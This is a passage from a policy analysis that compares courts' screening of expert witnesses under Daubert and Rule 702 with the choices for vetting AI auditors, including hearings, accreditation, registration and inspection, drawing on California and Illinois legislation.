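More recent evidence is somewhat more favourable to judges. For *Judges and Forensic Science Education* (2021), CSAFE, a centre for forensic statistics, surveyed 164 judges from 39 states. The judges considered DNA the most reliable kind of forensic evidence, and bite marks and shoeprints the least. They underestimated the error rates of most methods, but by much less than lay people, lawyers and even some forensic practitioners did. Judges with more training reported excluding more evidence, but the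 survey does not show whether they excluded the right evidence. All the respondents had attended courses at a national college for judges, so they may have been more interested in the subject than most of their colleagues. Even so, none reported more than a week of training specific to forensic science.

A judge who doesn't understand the technical evidence can still write a ruling that looks thorough. Groscup and colleagues (2002), in *The Effects of Daubert on the Admissibility of Expert Testimony*, analysed 693 appeals court opinions in criminal cases from the years around the *Daubert* decision. After the decision, judges wrote more about reliability but little about testing, peer review or error rates. Anyone reviewing vetting hearings for AI auditors could look for the same pattern in rulings that list the right factors but then rely on the auditor's credentials or reputation.

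### Exclusions rose after Daubert, then fell

For RAND's *Changes in the Standards for Admitting Expert Evidence in Federal Civil Cases* (2001), Lloyd Dixon and Brian Gill studied 399 opinions by federal trial judges in civil cases from January 1980 to June 1999. Before the Daubert decision, judges excluded roughly half of the challenged expert evidence. The share rose to as much as 70 percent in the years after the decision, then declined. Dixon and Gill concluded from the decline that both plaintiffs and defendants had begun to offer more credible evidence, according to Badertscher's *Judges exclude expert testimony* (2002).

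The best defence of the courts' record is that a count of rulings may miss weak experts whom lawyers decided not to use. A lawyer who expects the judge to exclude a weak expert may hire a better one, settle the case or never bring it. Exclusion rates would then understate the effect of screening, and a court known to be strict might exclude hardly anyone. The same would be true of hearings for AI auditors, so officials who wanted to know whether the hearings worked would have to record applications that auditors withdrew or never completed, as well as rejections.

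But the decline has other possible explanations. Judges may have become less strict, or lawyers may have started to challenge sound experts along with weak ones because challenges had become routine. Dixon told Badertscher that judges had tightened their standards, but that it was unclear whether Daubert was the cause or whether the change had improved matters in the courtroom. He also found that judges almost never used their power to appoint neutral experts to advise them.

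Federal judges' own accounts also suggest they became stricter. In surveys by Carol Krafka and colleagues, judges reported excluding or limiting expert evidence in 25 percent of cases before Daubert and 41 percent about five years after it. Yet Jurs and DeVito note that only 18 percent of the exclusions were for unreliability. Judges more often gave older reasons, such as irrelevance or a lack of qualifications.

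Helland and Klick (2009), in *Does Anyone Get Stopped at the Gate?*, tested whether parties hired different kinds of experts when a state adopted Daubert. In a large set of state court cases, they found very little sign that the experts' observable characteristics changed, even in lawsuits over defective products, where complaints about bad experts had been especially common.

That result weakens the defence, at least for state courts, but does not refute it, because an expert's recorded characteristics may reveal little about the quality of the expert's methods. The family in Kumho, for example, could have responded to a stricter court by keeping Dennis Carlson and paying him to test his method, and his recorded characteristics would have stayed the same.

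Researchers at the National Center for State Courts interviewed 13 judges and 20 lawyers in Delaware, which adopted the Daubert standard for screening expert testimony in 1999, and examined civil case filings there. As Jurs and DeVito recount, the researchers found no excessive cost or delay from the change, but also little overall impact.

### Which courts defendants choose

Cheng and Yoon wanted a measure that did not depend on written rulings, because most state trial judges' opinions go unpublished and most lawsuits never reach trial. In the state courts for which Cheng and Yoon cite figures, only 2.9 percent of tort cases (civil claims over injuries and similar harms) reached trial in the early 1990s.

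One study examined defendants' decisions about whether to move a case from state to federal court. A defendant sued in state court can often do this when the two sides come from different states, but has only 30 days. Federal courts have applied the Daubert standard since 1993. If defendants believe that Daubert keeps out more of their opponents' experts than Frye does, those in Frye states have an extra reason to move their cases, which disappears when the state adopts Daubert too.

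Connecticut switched from Frye to Daubert in 1997, while New York kept Frye. Cheng and Yoon compared Connecticut with five nearby New York counties from 1994 to 2000. Connecticut defendants moved 0.24 percent of tort cases to federal court in 1996 and 0.31 percent in 1998, which was not a statistically significant change relative to New York. The researchers then compared 16 states, allowing for differences between states and between years. Adopting Daubert changed a state's removal rate by about 0.005 percentage points, which was also not significant. They concluded that the choice between the two tests makes no practical difference. Daubert may have mattered mainly because it alerted judges everywhere, including those in Frye states, to the problem of bad science.

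The estimate was less precise than that conclusion suggests. Its margin of error was about plus or minus 0.17 percentage points, more than half of Connecticut's removal rate, so the study could have missed an effect large enough to interest policymakers.

Jurs and DeVito used the same sources, covering about 4 million cases from 1990 to 2000, and reached the opposite conclusion. In 13 states that used Frye before 1993 and for some time afterwards, defendants moved more cases to federal court after the federal courts adopted Daubert. When states later adopted Daubert themselves, defendants moved fewer. Jurs and DeVito argue that Cheng and Yoon miscounted some removals and wrongly combined states that had a Daubert-style test before the federal courts did, such as Oregon, with states that adopted one afterwards.

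The second result is easier to believe, since defendants' lawyers have campaigned for Daubert and probably wouldn't have done so if it made no difference. But the result shows only that defendants think Daubert helps them. They would be just as attracted to a judge who excluded plaintiffs' experts at random, whether or not the experts' testimony was sound.

### Patent cases before and after the 2023 amendment

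The counts that best track the latest change to Rule 702 come from patent lawsuits, and people with a professional interest in the subject compiled them. *Patent damages* (2025) covers rulings on experts who estimate how much money an infringer owes, and comes from CRA, a consultancy that supplies such experts. Ta, Burns and Azih (2025), in *How Amended Rule 702 Affects Testimony In Patent Litigation*, covered experts of every kind, but only in the four federal districts most popular for patent cases. They are lawyers at Perkins Coie, a firm that advises clients on challenges to expert testimony.

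| Count | Before the amendment | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| CRA: number of rulings | 165 (2023) | 159 (2024) |
| Judge excluded all or part of the testimony | about 41% | about 46% |
| Ta and colleagues: number of rulings | 55 (2022) | 31 (2024) |
| Judge admitted the testimony | 45% | 42% |
| Judge admitted some and excluded some | 33% | 56% |
| Judge excluded the testimony outright | 22% | 3% |

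Neither count shows a clear effect. With about 160 rulings a year, chance alone could easily produce a rise of five percentage points. CRA found that the exclusion rate in 2024 was only slightly above the average for 2015 to 2023, and concluded that judges regarded the amendment as a clarification. In the smaller count, judges may have moved from outright to partial exclusion, but 31 rulings are too few to establish this.

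Some judges had not noticed the amendment. Ta and colleagues found that 15 of the 31 rulings in 2024 still referred to the 2000 version of the rule, including all 14 from the Eastern District of Texas. Other judges still left defects in expert testimony to the jury. *Six months of Rule 702* (Callaway and Horgan-Kobelski, 2024) describes a Delaware judge who admitted an opinion based on a survey on the grounds that "mere technical unreliability" affects only the survey's weight. That is close to the reasoning the rulemakers had tried to stop. But the share of rulings that cited a presumption in favour of admission fell from 35 percent to 13 percent.

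Experience with these disputes does not seem to make judges stricter or more lenient. Five judges made 446 of the 1,314 rulings that CRA counted from 2015 to 2024, and they excluded testimony about as often as the other 232 judges did. A flat exclusion rate could also mean that lawyers responded to the amendment by preparing their experts better. Still, the example of the judges in Texas is a warning to anyone who writes criteria for AI auditors that new wording has no effect until the people who apply it have read it.

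### Forensic science and admission by precedent

The strongest evidence against courts as gatekeepers comes from criminal trials. For decades, judges let examiners tell juries that a hair, bite mark, shoeprint or bullet came from a particular person or weapon, although nobody had measured how often these examiners were wrong.

For *Invalid Forensic Science Testimony and Wrongful Convictions* (2009), Brandon Garrett and Peter Neufeld read the trial transcripts of 137 people who were convicted after forensic analysts testified for the prosecution, and whom DNA tests later cleared. In 82 of the trials, or 60 percent, an analyst misstated the scientific data or drew a conclusion that no data supported. The invalid testimony came from 72 analysts at 52 laboratories, practices or hospitals, so a few bad analysts could not account for it. Defence lawyers rarely questioned it and rarely had experts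 of their own.

Wrongly convicted people are not typical defendants, so the 60 percent figure is not the error rate of forensic testimony in general. Most of the trials also took place before Daubert. The study does show that cross-examination, which Daubert recommends for challenging shaky evidence, often did not happen.

Two official reviews then examined the forensic methods. In 2009 a committee of the National Research Council reported that DNA analysis was the only method rigorously shown to link evidence consistently to one person or source. In 2016 the president's science advisers asked for studies in which examiners compare samples whose true source the researchers know. They accepted fingerprint comparison but warned that it produced false matches more often than jurors were likely to expect. They rejected bite-mark comparison and found only one properly designed study of matching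 bullets to guns.

*The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*, by Capra, recalls that most courts kept to their precedents despite the two reviews, which was part of why the rules committee decided against writing a manual of good practice. Before the reviews, in *United States v. Mahone* (2006), an appeals court found nothing wrong with testimony that a method of comparing shoeprints had an error rate of zero. In *United States v. Casey*, four years after the first review, a ballistics expert claimed to be 100 percent certain of a match. The judge admitted the testimony to remain "faithful to the long-standing tradition" of letting qualified ballistics experts testify without limits.

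Such a tradition can begin when one judge admits a new kind of expert, perhaps in a case where the public badly wants a conviction. The next judge cites the first, and appeals courts defer to both. After some years, it is easier for a judge to admit the method by citing colleagues than to exclude it and explain why so many of them were wrong. Risinger (2000), in *Navigating Expert Reliability*, gives handwriting comparison as an example. He and two colleagues had earlier suggested that pressure for a conviction in the Lindbergh baby case of the 1930s helped handwriting examiners gain acceptance as scientists.

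A ruling that cites earlier admissions of a method instead of test results is a clear sign that the court accepted the method because other courts had. AI auditing is young enough to avoid this problem. But if California designates its first auditors before anyone has measured how often they miss real flaws, later applicants will be able to argue that they use the same methods as auditors the state has already accepted.

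Incentives reinforced the effect of precedent. Capra quotes a federal judge, Lewis Kaplan, on a survey in which 84 percent of lawyers said an expert's adamant support for their position was important in hiring, and 64 percent of experts thought a willingness to draw firm conclusions helped them get hired. The Justice Department, whose prosecutors use forensic examiners, also strongly influences the rules that govern those examiners. By Capra's account, rulemakers have adopted only one amendment to the rules of evidence over the department's objection since 1996. AI companies could gain similar influence through California's working groups.

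### Who can afford to object

Judges usually wait for an objection, so it matters who can afford to make one. Risinger compared the nearly 1,600 American court opinions that cited Daubert between July 1993 and August 1999 with opinions that cited Frye in an earlier period of the same length. In federal trial courts, civil opinions rose from 17 to 584 and criminal opinions from 12 to 65. The rule the Supreme Court had interpreted applies equally to both kinds of case, but civil litigants used it far more.

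Civil defendants who challenged their opponents' experts also succeeded much more often than criminal defendants did. In the civil appeals that Risinger studied, defendants attacking plaintiffs' experts brought about 90 percent of the challenges and won about two-thirds of them. In the criminal appeals, defendants challenged the government's experts 67 times, and the prosecution prevailed in all but 6. When prosecutors challenged defendants' experts, the defendants usually lost. Similarly, Groscup and colleagues found no significant change in how often courts admitted expert evidence in criminal cases after Daubert.

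The figure of 6 in 67 probably exaggerates the difficulty of challenging a government expert at trial. Most of the appeals came from people a jury had convicted. A defendant who persuaded the trial judge to exclude the government's expert had no reason to appeal that ruling, and might have gone free. Appeals judges also defer to trial judges on whether to admit an expert's testimony.

Stronger science in criminal cases could explain part of the gap between civil and criminal cases, because prosecutors can rely on DNA, while plaintiffs in poisoning cases often have only weak evidence of what made them ill. But the two official reviews make it hard to believe that government experts deserved to win nine times out of ten. Judges may have less sympathy for people accused of crimes. Money is another likely cause, because a company facing a large damages claim can hire specialist lawyers and rival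 scientists, which few criminal defendants can afford. Risinger's counts cannot separate these explanations. He feared a system that protected the "pocketbooks of civil defendants" from unreliable experts but not people facing prison, even though the law considers a wrongful conviction the worse mistake.

Patent cases are a useful comparison because both sides can usually afford to litigate. From 2015 to 2024, CRA found, judges excluded all or part of the testimony in 46 percent of rulings on defendants' damages experts and 41 percent of rulings on plaintiffs' experts. These results are much less lopsided than those in criminal cases. That is what one would expect if money mattered, but it does not prove that money explains the difference, since patent disputes differ from criminal trials in many other ways.

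AI audits could easily produce the same imbalance. A developer has the money to challenge an auditor chosen by a regulator, or one who has published criticism of its models. It has no reason to challenge an auditor it picked itself, and the people a dangerous model might harm will rarely know enough about the auditor to object. If only the auditors that developers disliked were challenged, a high rejection rate would not be evidence that the hearings were keeping out bad auditors.

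## Choosing between a hearing, accreditation, registration and government examiners

A court-style hearing works badly when nobody has the motive or the money to object, but governments have other ways to screen auditors. They can inspect auditors against a written standard, list them without inspecting them, check their work afterwards, or employ examiners. They can also let anyone publish an assessment and leave readers to judge it. Some professions face several of these checks at once. In the United States, for example, states license accountants, and a national regulator registers and inspects the firms that audit public companies.

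| Gate | What it examines | When it acts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing for each audit | One auditor's fitness and methods for one job | Before the audit | Expert time and delay, repeated for every audit |
| Accreditation | An auditor's staff and procedures, against a standard | Before the auditor takes work, and at renewal | Writing the standard and inspecting auditors |
| Registration | Whether the auditor supplied the required information | Before the auditor takes work | Running the list and handling complaints |
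| Later inspection | The files of finished audits | After the report | A permanent staff of inspectors |
| Government examiners or an appointed panel | The developer or model itself | At any time | Recruiting and keeping scarce experts |
| No gate | Nothing in advance | After publication | Readers' time, and harm from misleading reports |

### A hearing for each audit

Before starting work, an auditor would submit its plan and answer questions about it at a hearing. Suppose a firm plans to test whether a new model can break into company networks by giving it 40 hacking puzzles. An accreditation inspector would probably check that the firm employs security specialists and keeps good records. At the hearing, someone could also ask why solving puzzles predicts success against a defended network, and what the firm would conclude if the model solved half of them.

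A hearing does not need an agreed standard, because the auditor has to justify its own method. That is useful in a field where methods change within months. However, each hearing would take up the time of a presiding officer and technical advisers, and two officers could rule differently on similar plans, as judges can in court.

A hearing could also make auditors too rigid. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors must be free to change the scope of their work during an assessment, because important problems may only emerge then. The proposal's many contributors include staff of organisations that test AI models. An auditor with an approved plan might stick to it just to avoid a second hearing. A better ruling would approve a question and a general approach, and let the auditor explain later changes in writing.

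### Accreditation and the PIP implants

The main international standard for accrediting AI auditors is ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025. It sets requirements for certification firms, including the competence of their auditors, and a national accreditation body checks that each firm meets them. The firms audit companies against an earlier standard, ISO/IEC 42001, and issue certificates. That standard sets requirements for a company's "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews it uses to control its AI work.

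This chain suits compliance audits much better than tests of models or safeguards. A firm could meet ISO/IEC 42006 without ever trying to get a dangerous answer out of a model, because the standard is for firms that certify management systems. Much of the standard would still be relevant to an Illinois auditor, who must assess a developer's internal controls.

The *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation covers firms that test applications built on generative AI, and was due to open in the third quarter of 2026. Assessors check a firm's claims about specific testing services against guidelines, such as the government's starter kit for testing applications based on language models. They also look at the firm's track record, finances and capacity, and require it to commit to doing business in Singapore. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months, after which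 the firm must apply for renewal.

AI Verify Foundation says accreditation recognises a firm's competence within a documented scope and does not guarantee that a system the firm has tested is safe. The assessment does not cover later changes to the system or risks that arise when a customer connects it to other software. The scheme is aimed at businesses that buy or deploy AI applications, so passing it would not show that a firm could assess whether a frontier model might help someone build a biological weapon.

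Accreditation can fail even when the auditor has the right status and follows the rules. Under EU law, makers of breast implants needed approval from a "notified body", a private certifier designated by a national government. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) used the German certifier TÜV Rheinland. PIP secretly filled many of its implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel it had declared. By the time French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants.

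The EU's Court of Justice noted in a 2017 judgment, *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, that the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, had visited PIP eight times in ten years and had announced every visit. It had never examined the implants or PIP's business records. The patient who brought the case argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the industrial silicone. The Court held that the law then in force gave certifiers no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, although they had to act on evidence that a device might break the rules.

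AI auditors could easily make the same mistake. A developer could show an auditor a good testing process and a model prepared for the audit, then release a different version. An accreditation standard should therefore require auditors to check the model that customers use, sometimes without warning. EU lawmakers responded to a similar problem in medical devices with a 2017 reform that requires certifiers to visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years.

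Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article in Fortune, points out that the White House accord calls for independent assessments without saying who is qualified to make them, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of methods and conflicts of interest, and independent review of the assessors' work, with accreditation "where appropriate". Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from such rules, as the article discloses. But Desai also concedes that neither technical testers nor professional auditors are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system, which is a good reason to accredit firms for particular jobs rather than for AI auditing in general.

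### Registration without a test

California will collect information about auditors for its registry without assessing their quality. According to the text of AB 1405 on CalMatters, an auditor must list its certifications and the laws under which it works, and describe its services in no more than 500 words. It must also supply a standard operating procedure that explains its protocols and the basis for any claim that they are accurate, reliable or valid. The state will publish these details with a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

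The operating procedures could be the most valuable part of the registry. Rival auditors and critics of the developers could compare what an audit firm claims with what it later does, much as lawyers search an expert's past testimony for contradictions. But auditors may redact trade secrets, and a firm with no evidence for its methods can avoid making claims about their accuracy.

The closest thing to a hearing comes when the agency plans to remove a registered auditor from the list. It must first give the auditor written notice of its reasons and a reasonable opportunity to fix the problem or contest the decision. The process is different for licensed accountants, whom the state's Board of Accountancy investigates if the agency decides they have broken the rules.

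Registration costs money even if it only produces a list of auditors. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) gives the agency's own estimate that an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. That would cover the website, staff and complaint handling, but no examination of auditors' competence. The Board of Accountancy also warned the committee of inconsistencies in who would perform the audits and how, and of overlap between regulators.

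### Inspecting auditors after the fact

After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, or PCAOB, in 2002. The PCAOB is a non-profit corporation that the US securities regulator supervises. It registers the firms that audit public companies, sets standards for their work, and sends inspectors to read the files of selected audits. Inspectors visit the largest firms every year and most others at least once every three years. The board can fine a firm or revoke its registration.

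PCAOB inspectors found that the firm had too little evidence for its opinion in 39 percent of the audits they reviewed in 2024, down from 46 percent in 2023. The rate for the four largest American firms was 20 percent. These figures probably overstate the problem across all audits, because inspectors deliberately choose many of the riskier ones. The figures also do not mean that the companies' accounts were wrong.

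They are still a reason to doubt that approving good firms will secure good AI audits. Financial auditors have licences, detailed standards and long experience, yet many of the audits that inspectors picked had serious gaps. The firms' credentials would not have revealed these gaps, which inspectors found by reading the audit files.

Inspection has its own weaknesses. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, and staff reworked some of the files. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle charges over this and other misconduct. Inspectors also check an audit after investors have relied on the report. The delay could matter more with a frontier model, because one with a dangerous ability may have been in public use for months before anyone checks the audit.

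Nevertheless, Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. It would be a non-profit, so it could pay more than government salaries, but its standards would take effect only after government approval. It would accredit auditors, evaluate their work, and fine them or withdraw their credentials for serious failures. To limit the industry's influence, many of its board members would come from outside both AI and auditing, and several governments could share the power to appoint and remove them.

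Their most useful suggestion is that a second auditor should sometimes repeat an audit with the same access. This would test the result itself, whereas a review of the files may only show that the first auditor documented its work well. Repeating a model test would require the developer to keep the exact version that the first auditor tested, along with the surrounding software.

Such a body would be slow to build and could be expensive. The PCAOB had a budget of about $400 million in 2025, although it oversees far more audits than an AI regulator would. Brundage and colleagues accept that new laws may take time, and expect pressure from customers, investors and insurers to substitute for them at first. They also propose tiered accreditation, in which everyone would need basic competence in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and specialists could earn endorsements in fields such as biosecurity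 or information security.

### Government examiners and appointed panels

A government can also examine developers itself. American regulators keep examiners inside the largest banks and inspectors at nuclear power plants, where they can see daily operations. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI auditors, who would have at least as much access to information as ordinary employees. An on-site examiner could notice changes to a developer's safeguards between annual audits that a visiting auditor might miss.

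The European Union's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts to advise officials at the European Commission's AI Office on the most capable general-purpose models. In 2025 the Commission sought 60 members for renewable two-year terms, and required them to be independent of AI developers. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission can then evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts, including panel members, to do so on its behalf.

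The developer does not pick or pay these experts, which removes the most obvious pressure on a private auditor. But a panel member may know a great deal about biological weapons and very little about measuring a language model's abilities, so a place on the panel is weak evidence that someone is qualified for a particular evaluation. The Commission would still have to ask much the same questions about a member's methods as a presiding officer would ask at a hearing.

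Government examiners are also hard to recruit, because AI companies want the same people and pay them more. A small team can come to depend on the developers for technical explanations, and a new administration can cut the team's budget or change its priorities. These are practical reasons not to rely on examiners alone, but a government that screens private auditors will need some technical staff anyway.

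### Letting readers judge

If there were no vetting, any auditor could publish findings without permission. Outsiders who would not have applied for accreditation have found real problems this way. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, describes how Twitter users noticed in 2020 that the company's automatic image-cropping tool favoured white faces over Black ones. Twitter later confirmed this.

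A frontier audit is different because much of the evidence is secret. Twitter users could repeat the cropping test with their own photographs, but readers of a frontier audit cannot inspect the developer's internal records or retest an unreleased model. They have to trust the auditor, and often see only a redacted summary.

Independent analysis of audits could help readers judge them. Brundage and colleagues recommend that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for this analysis. The analysts would check, for example, whether a report gives enough detail for others to repeat the work, and whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. But Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that public pressure has limits and that formal incentives will eventually be necessary. A developer that doesn't face public pressure could keep hiring a lenient auditor.

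Anyone should still be free to publish an assessment, whichever scheme a government chooses. A hearing or accreditation scheme needs to control only which assessments satisfy a legal duty. If it also controlled who may publish, it could silence the independent researchers who are most likely to notice what an approved auditor has missed.

### The dispute over state designation

The dispute over California's SB 813 was largely about whether a state should approve AI auditors before the field has settled on methods. In a letter to the bill's author five days before the final vote, the Business Software Alliance (2026) argued that California was about to create a class of government-approved auditors before deciding which uses of AI needed outside checks or what an audit of those uses should evaluate. The group also argued that state approval could favour particular methods before anyone knew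 whether they were the best ones.

The letter also criticised the bill's criteria, and most of this criticism applies to the law as enacted. The law does not require applicants to have a minimum amount of experience, a record of similar audits, recognised accreditation or independent validation of their methods. The version of the statute on GovBuddy requires applicants to submit the benchmarks, metrics and methodologies they propose to use, but does not explain how the state should judge whether these are sound. The Business Software Alliance fears that customers and courts will treat designation as proof of quality anyway. It would rather California built on international standards and accreditation, and asks lawmakers to rely on companies' own risk management and impact assessments for high-risk uses.

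The California Chamber of Commerce raised a related objection to the earlier version of SB 813, which would have given the task to a seven-member commission. It argued, in a passage quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, that no seven people could understand auditing across health care, finance, cybersecurity and every other field that uses AI. Standards organisations can draw on thousands of specialists. In a separate letter about AB 1405, the Chamber and three technology groups called the field of AI auditing "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standard procedures and rules of professional conduct. One of those groups, TechNet, also opposed SB 813, warning that Ohio and Connecticut were pursuing their own schemes and that developers could face conflicting demands.

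Legislators met part of this opposition by dropping the commission and telling the agency to follow existing audit standards where practicable.

These groups represent companies that might have to pay for audits, including OpenAI and Microsoft, which are members of the Business Software Alliance. But hostility to audits cannot fully explain the objections, since OpenAI publicly supported the Illinois law that made audits compulsory. The Alliance's members also include EY, an accounting firm that could sell audits.

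The advocacy group Fathom sponsored SB 813. In Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, governments would set safety goals and authorise expert organisations, independent of both government and industry, to decide how to measure whether a company had met them. Certification would be voluntary. The appeal is that specialists could update technical criteria much faster than legislators could amend a statute, and the public would not have to trust developers to police themselves. Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, also gave a political reason. According to his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, California had to act because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to.

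Under Fathom's marketplace model, developers would choose among approved verifiers, who may compete by being lenient. To guard against this, the state would have to inspect the verifiers' work and withdraw approval from bad ones, which requires the same technical judgment as approving them.

Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, that a government that acts early may entrench bad policies, while one that waits may leave the public exposed to serious risks. Virginia chose to study designation first, and Fathom (2026) welcomed that decision as progress. Even the strongest supporters of designation therefore do not insist that every state start immediately.

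The opponents are right that a state credential could give weak auditors unearned credibility. Their argument for delay is less convincing. Developers have already agreed to hire auditors, and Illinois will soon require it, so if no government judges the auditors, that job will fall to the developers. The opponents' preferred remedy is also incomplete, because ISO/IEC 42006 covers the certification of management systems and does not establish that a firm can test a frontier model. California could wait years for a standard that establishes this.

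The Center for Democracy and Technology is more concerned with what the auditors will be asked to do. Its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could miss the most consequential risks, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Vetting the auditors could not have fixed that law, because even an excellent auditor would have been answering too narrow a question. In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Bogen (2025), who works at the Center, says any scheme needs clear goals, a suitable mix of methods, specific metrics and money for independent oversight.

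### When a hearing is worth the cost

A hearing is most useful when auditors' methods are too unsettled for a fixed standard. If experts agreed on how to measure a model's ability to help with cyberattacks, an inspector could check that an auditor followed the agreed procedure, and a hearing would add little. Without such agreement, an inspector has nothing to check the method against, so somebody has to ask the auditor why the method should work.

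The number of audits matters too. Nobody has run such a hearing, so any cost figure is a guess. If each hearing cost the state $200,000, ten a year would cost $2 million, less than the lowest estimate for California's registry, and five hundred would cost $100 million. Six companies signed the White House accord, and the Illinois thresholds probably cover a similar number. Hearings therefore look affordable for frontier audits, but they would not be for audits of every company that uses AI to screen job applicants.

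A bad audit must also be harmful enough to justify the delay and expense of a hearing. An auditor who wrongly reassures officials about a catastrophic risk, as Illinois defines the term, could do harm that far outweighs both. For most other AI audits, accreditation with occasional inspections would be cheaper and probably good enough.

### Accreditation first, then a short hearing

Even for frontier audits, examining a firm's finances, security and general training before every job would be wasteful. A two-stage design would check these each year through accreditation, then use a short hearing before each audit to decide whether the firm was fit to do it.

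| Issue | Standing accreditation | Hearing before each audit |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Does the firm employ specialists in the fields it offers? | Are the right specialists on this team? |
| Methods | Has the firm documented and tested its usual methods? | Can they answer the question about this model? |
| Access | Can the firm protect confidential material? | Will this developer's security rules leave it enough evidence? |
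| Independence | Does the firm have rules for finding conflicts of interest? | Does it have ties to this developer? |

The hearing could often be finished in half a day, because the presiding officer would rely on the accreditation for general matters unless someone produced new evidence against it. The auditor would submit its plan in advance, and objections would have to address the particular job. A firm accredited for compliance audits would have to show much more before testing safeguards. Small specialist teams could still take part. Brundage and colleagues would let people without accreditation do limited work, such as technical analysis, with a lead auditor responsible for the whole audit.

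The main danger is that the hearing would become a formality. Judges admitted weak forensic methods for decades because earlier judges had done so, and a presiding officer might defer to an accreditation certificate in the same way. To prevent this, the rules should state that accreditation is not evidence that a method suits the model being audited, and should require the officer to give reasons in every ruling for finding that the method does or does not suit it.

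Neither stage can show whether the auditor then did the work properly. That requires someone to check at least a sample of finished audits. AB 1405 would help in California, because the version on CalMatters requires registered auditors to keep the documentation behind their results for at least ten years.

No state has the legal basis for both stages yet. California's agency could build the first through its designation criteria, but SB 813 requires no audits to which it could attach a hearing. Illinois requires audits, but no official approves the auditor. A legislature that wanted both stages could start with the hearings, because they don't need a finished standard. Each ruling would have to explain why a method was or was not good enough, and after a few years drafters could draw on those explanations to write an accreditation standard.

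## Who decides, who objects and what must be disclosed

In a lawsuit over a drug, the manufacturer pays lawyers and scientists to find weaknesses in the plaintiff's expert testimony. A hearing on an AI auditor would have no such opponent. The developer and its auditor both want officials to accept the report, and nobody earns anything by showing that the auditor's method doesn't work. Brundage and colleagues warn that if audits become too flexible, developers will shop around for a favourable opinion and auditors will cut corners.

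A vetting hearing needs an objector, whose job is to argue that the auditor is unfit, because a presiding officer who questions the auditor without one may miss flaws. The judges in Kovera and McAuliff's experiment had no opposing lawyer to help them, and they did not screen out flawed research. A reviewer's aim also matters. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes an outside review of a missile defence system, which found that the system might launch by accident. Someone involved in the review partly credited the reviewers' mindset, because they had no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

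### Finding an objector

A state attorney general could send a lawyer. The office has legal powers and experience with confidential evidence, and in Illinois it will already receive a redacted copy of each audit. But few of its lawyers know much about testing language models, and they would not learn enough from a handful of hearings a year. Most state attorneys general are also elected, and may want to look tough on an unpopular company or friendly to a large employer.

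A standing public advocate would have more time to learn. Many American states have an office that argues for consumers when an electricity company asks to raise its prices, since no single household could afford to. A similar office for AI audits would read every auditor's filing and could notice when a firm made different claims about the same method in two hearings. Two or three staff might be enough for ten hearings a year. But the legislature could cut such a small office's budget after one unwelcome objection. The staff might also grow friendly with auditors they meet every month, or object to good ones to prove that the office is needed.

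Rival auditors know best where the methods fail. They would profit from a competitor's rejection, but a self-interested objection can still be right, and most challenges to experts in court come from someone who stands to gain. The bigger problem is that the field is small. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are developers, acknowledges that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. If five firms kept meeting in the same hearings, they might all find it safer to stop criticising one another. Rivals could usefully submit written criticism or testify, but they should not run the case against a competitor.

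Civil society groups have other motives for objecting, but most lack the money. California's utilities commission addresses this by repaying the costs of groups that contribute substantially to a decision and could not otherwise afford to take part in its proceedings. Paying afterwards discourages frivolous objections, but a small group may not be able to wait. A state might therefore advance part of the money. Some groups, however, take donations from people with a stake in AI companies, and others oppose frontier AI altogether and might challenge every auditor. Officials would also hesitate to give confidential files to an organisation that campaigns against the developer.

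### Experts appointed by the court

The presiding officer could also appoint an expert. Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a federal judge appoint either someone the parties nominate or someone neither side proposed. The expert reports findings to both sides and can be questioned by their lawyers. A judge can also consult a technical adviser, who explains the subject in private and usually does not testify.

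Judges rarely use Rule 706 to appoint experts. *Court-Appointed Experts* (Cecil and Willging, 1993) reports that 86 of the 431 federal trial judges who answered its survey, or 20 percent, had ever done so, about half of them only once. *Utilization of Rules 614 and 706 in Fact-Finding* (Jurs, 2013) found a similar share, 22 percent, among 118 state judges in Iowa, Nebraska and North Dakota.

Judges seem reluctant to appoint experts even though most think they can be useful. In Cecil and Willging's survey, 87 percent of those who answered the question thought appointed experts could help in some cases. That is hard to reconcile with a 1998 survey, cited by Jurs, in which 74 percent of federal judges said they would never consider appointing one. When Cecil and Willging asked 81 judges why appointments were so rare, 50 said that few cases needed one, and 39 cited respect for the adversarial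 system, in which each side presents its own evidence. Others mentioned the difficulty of finding and paying a suitable person, or said that judges often noticed the need only just before trial. These reasons are much weaker in a vetting hearing, because there is no working contest between two sides to respect and officials know from the start that they will need help.

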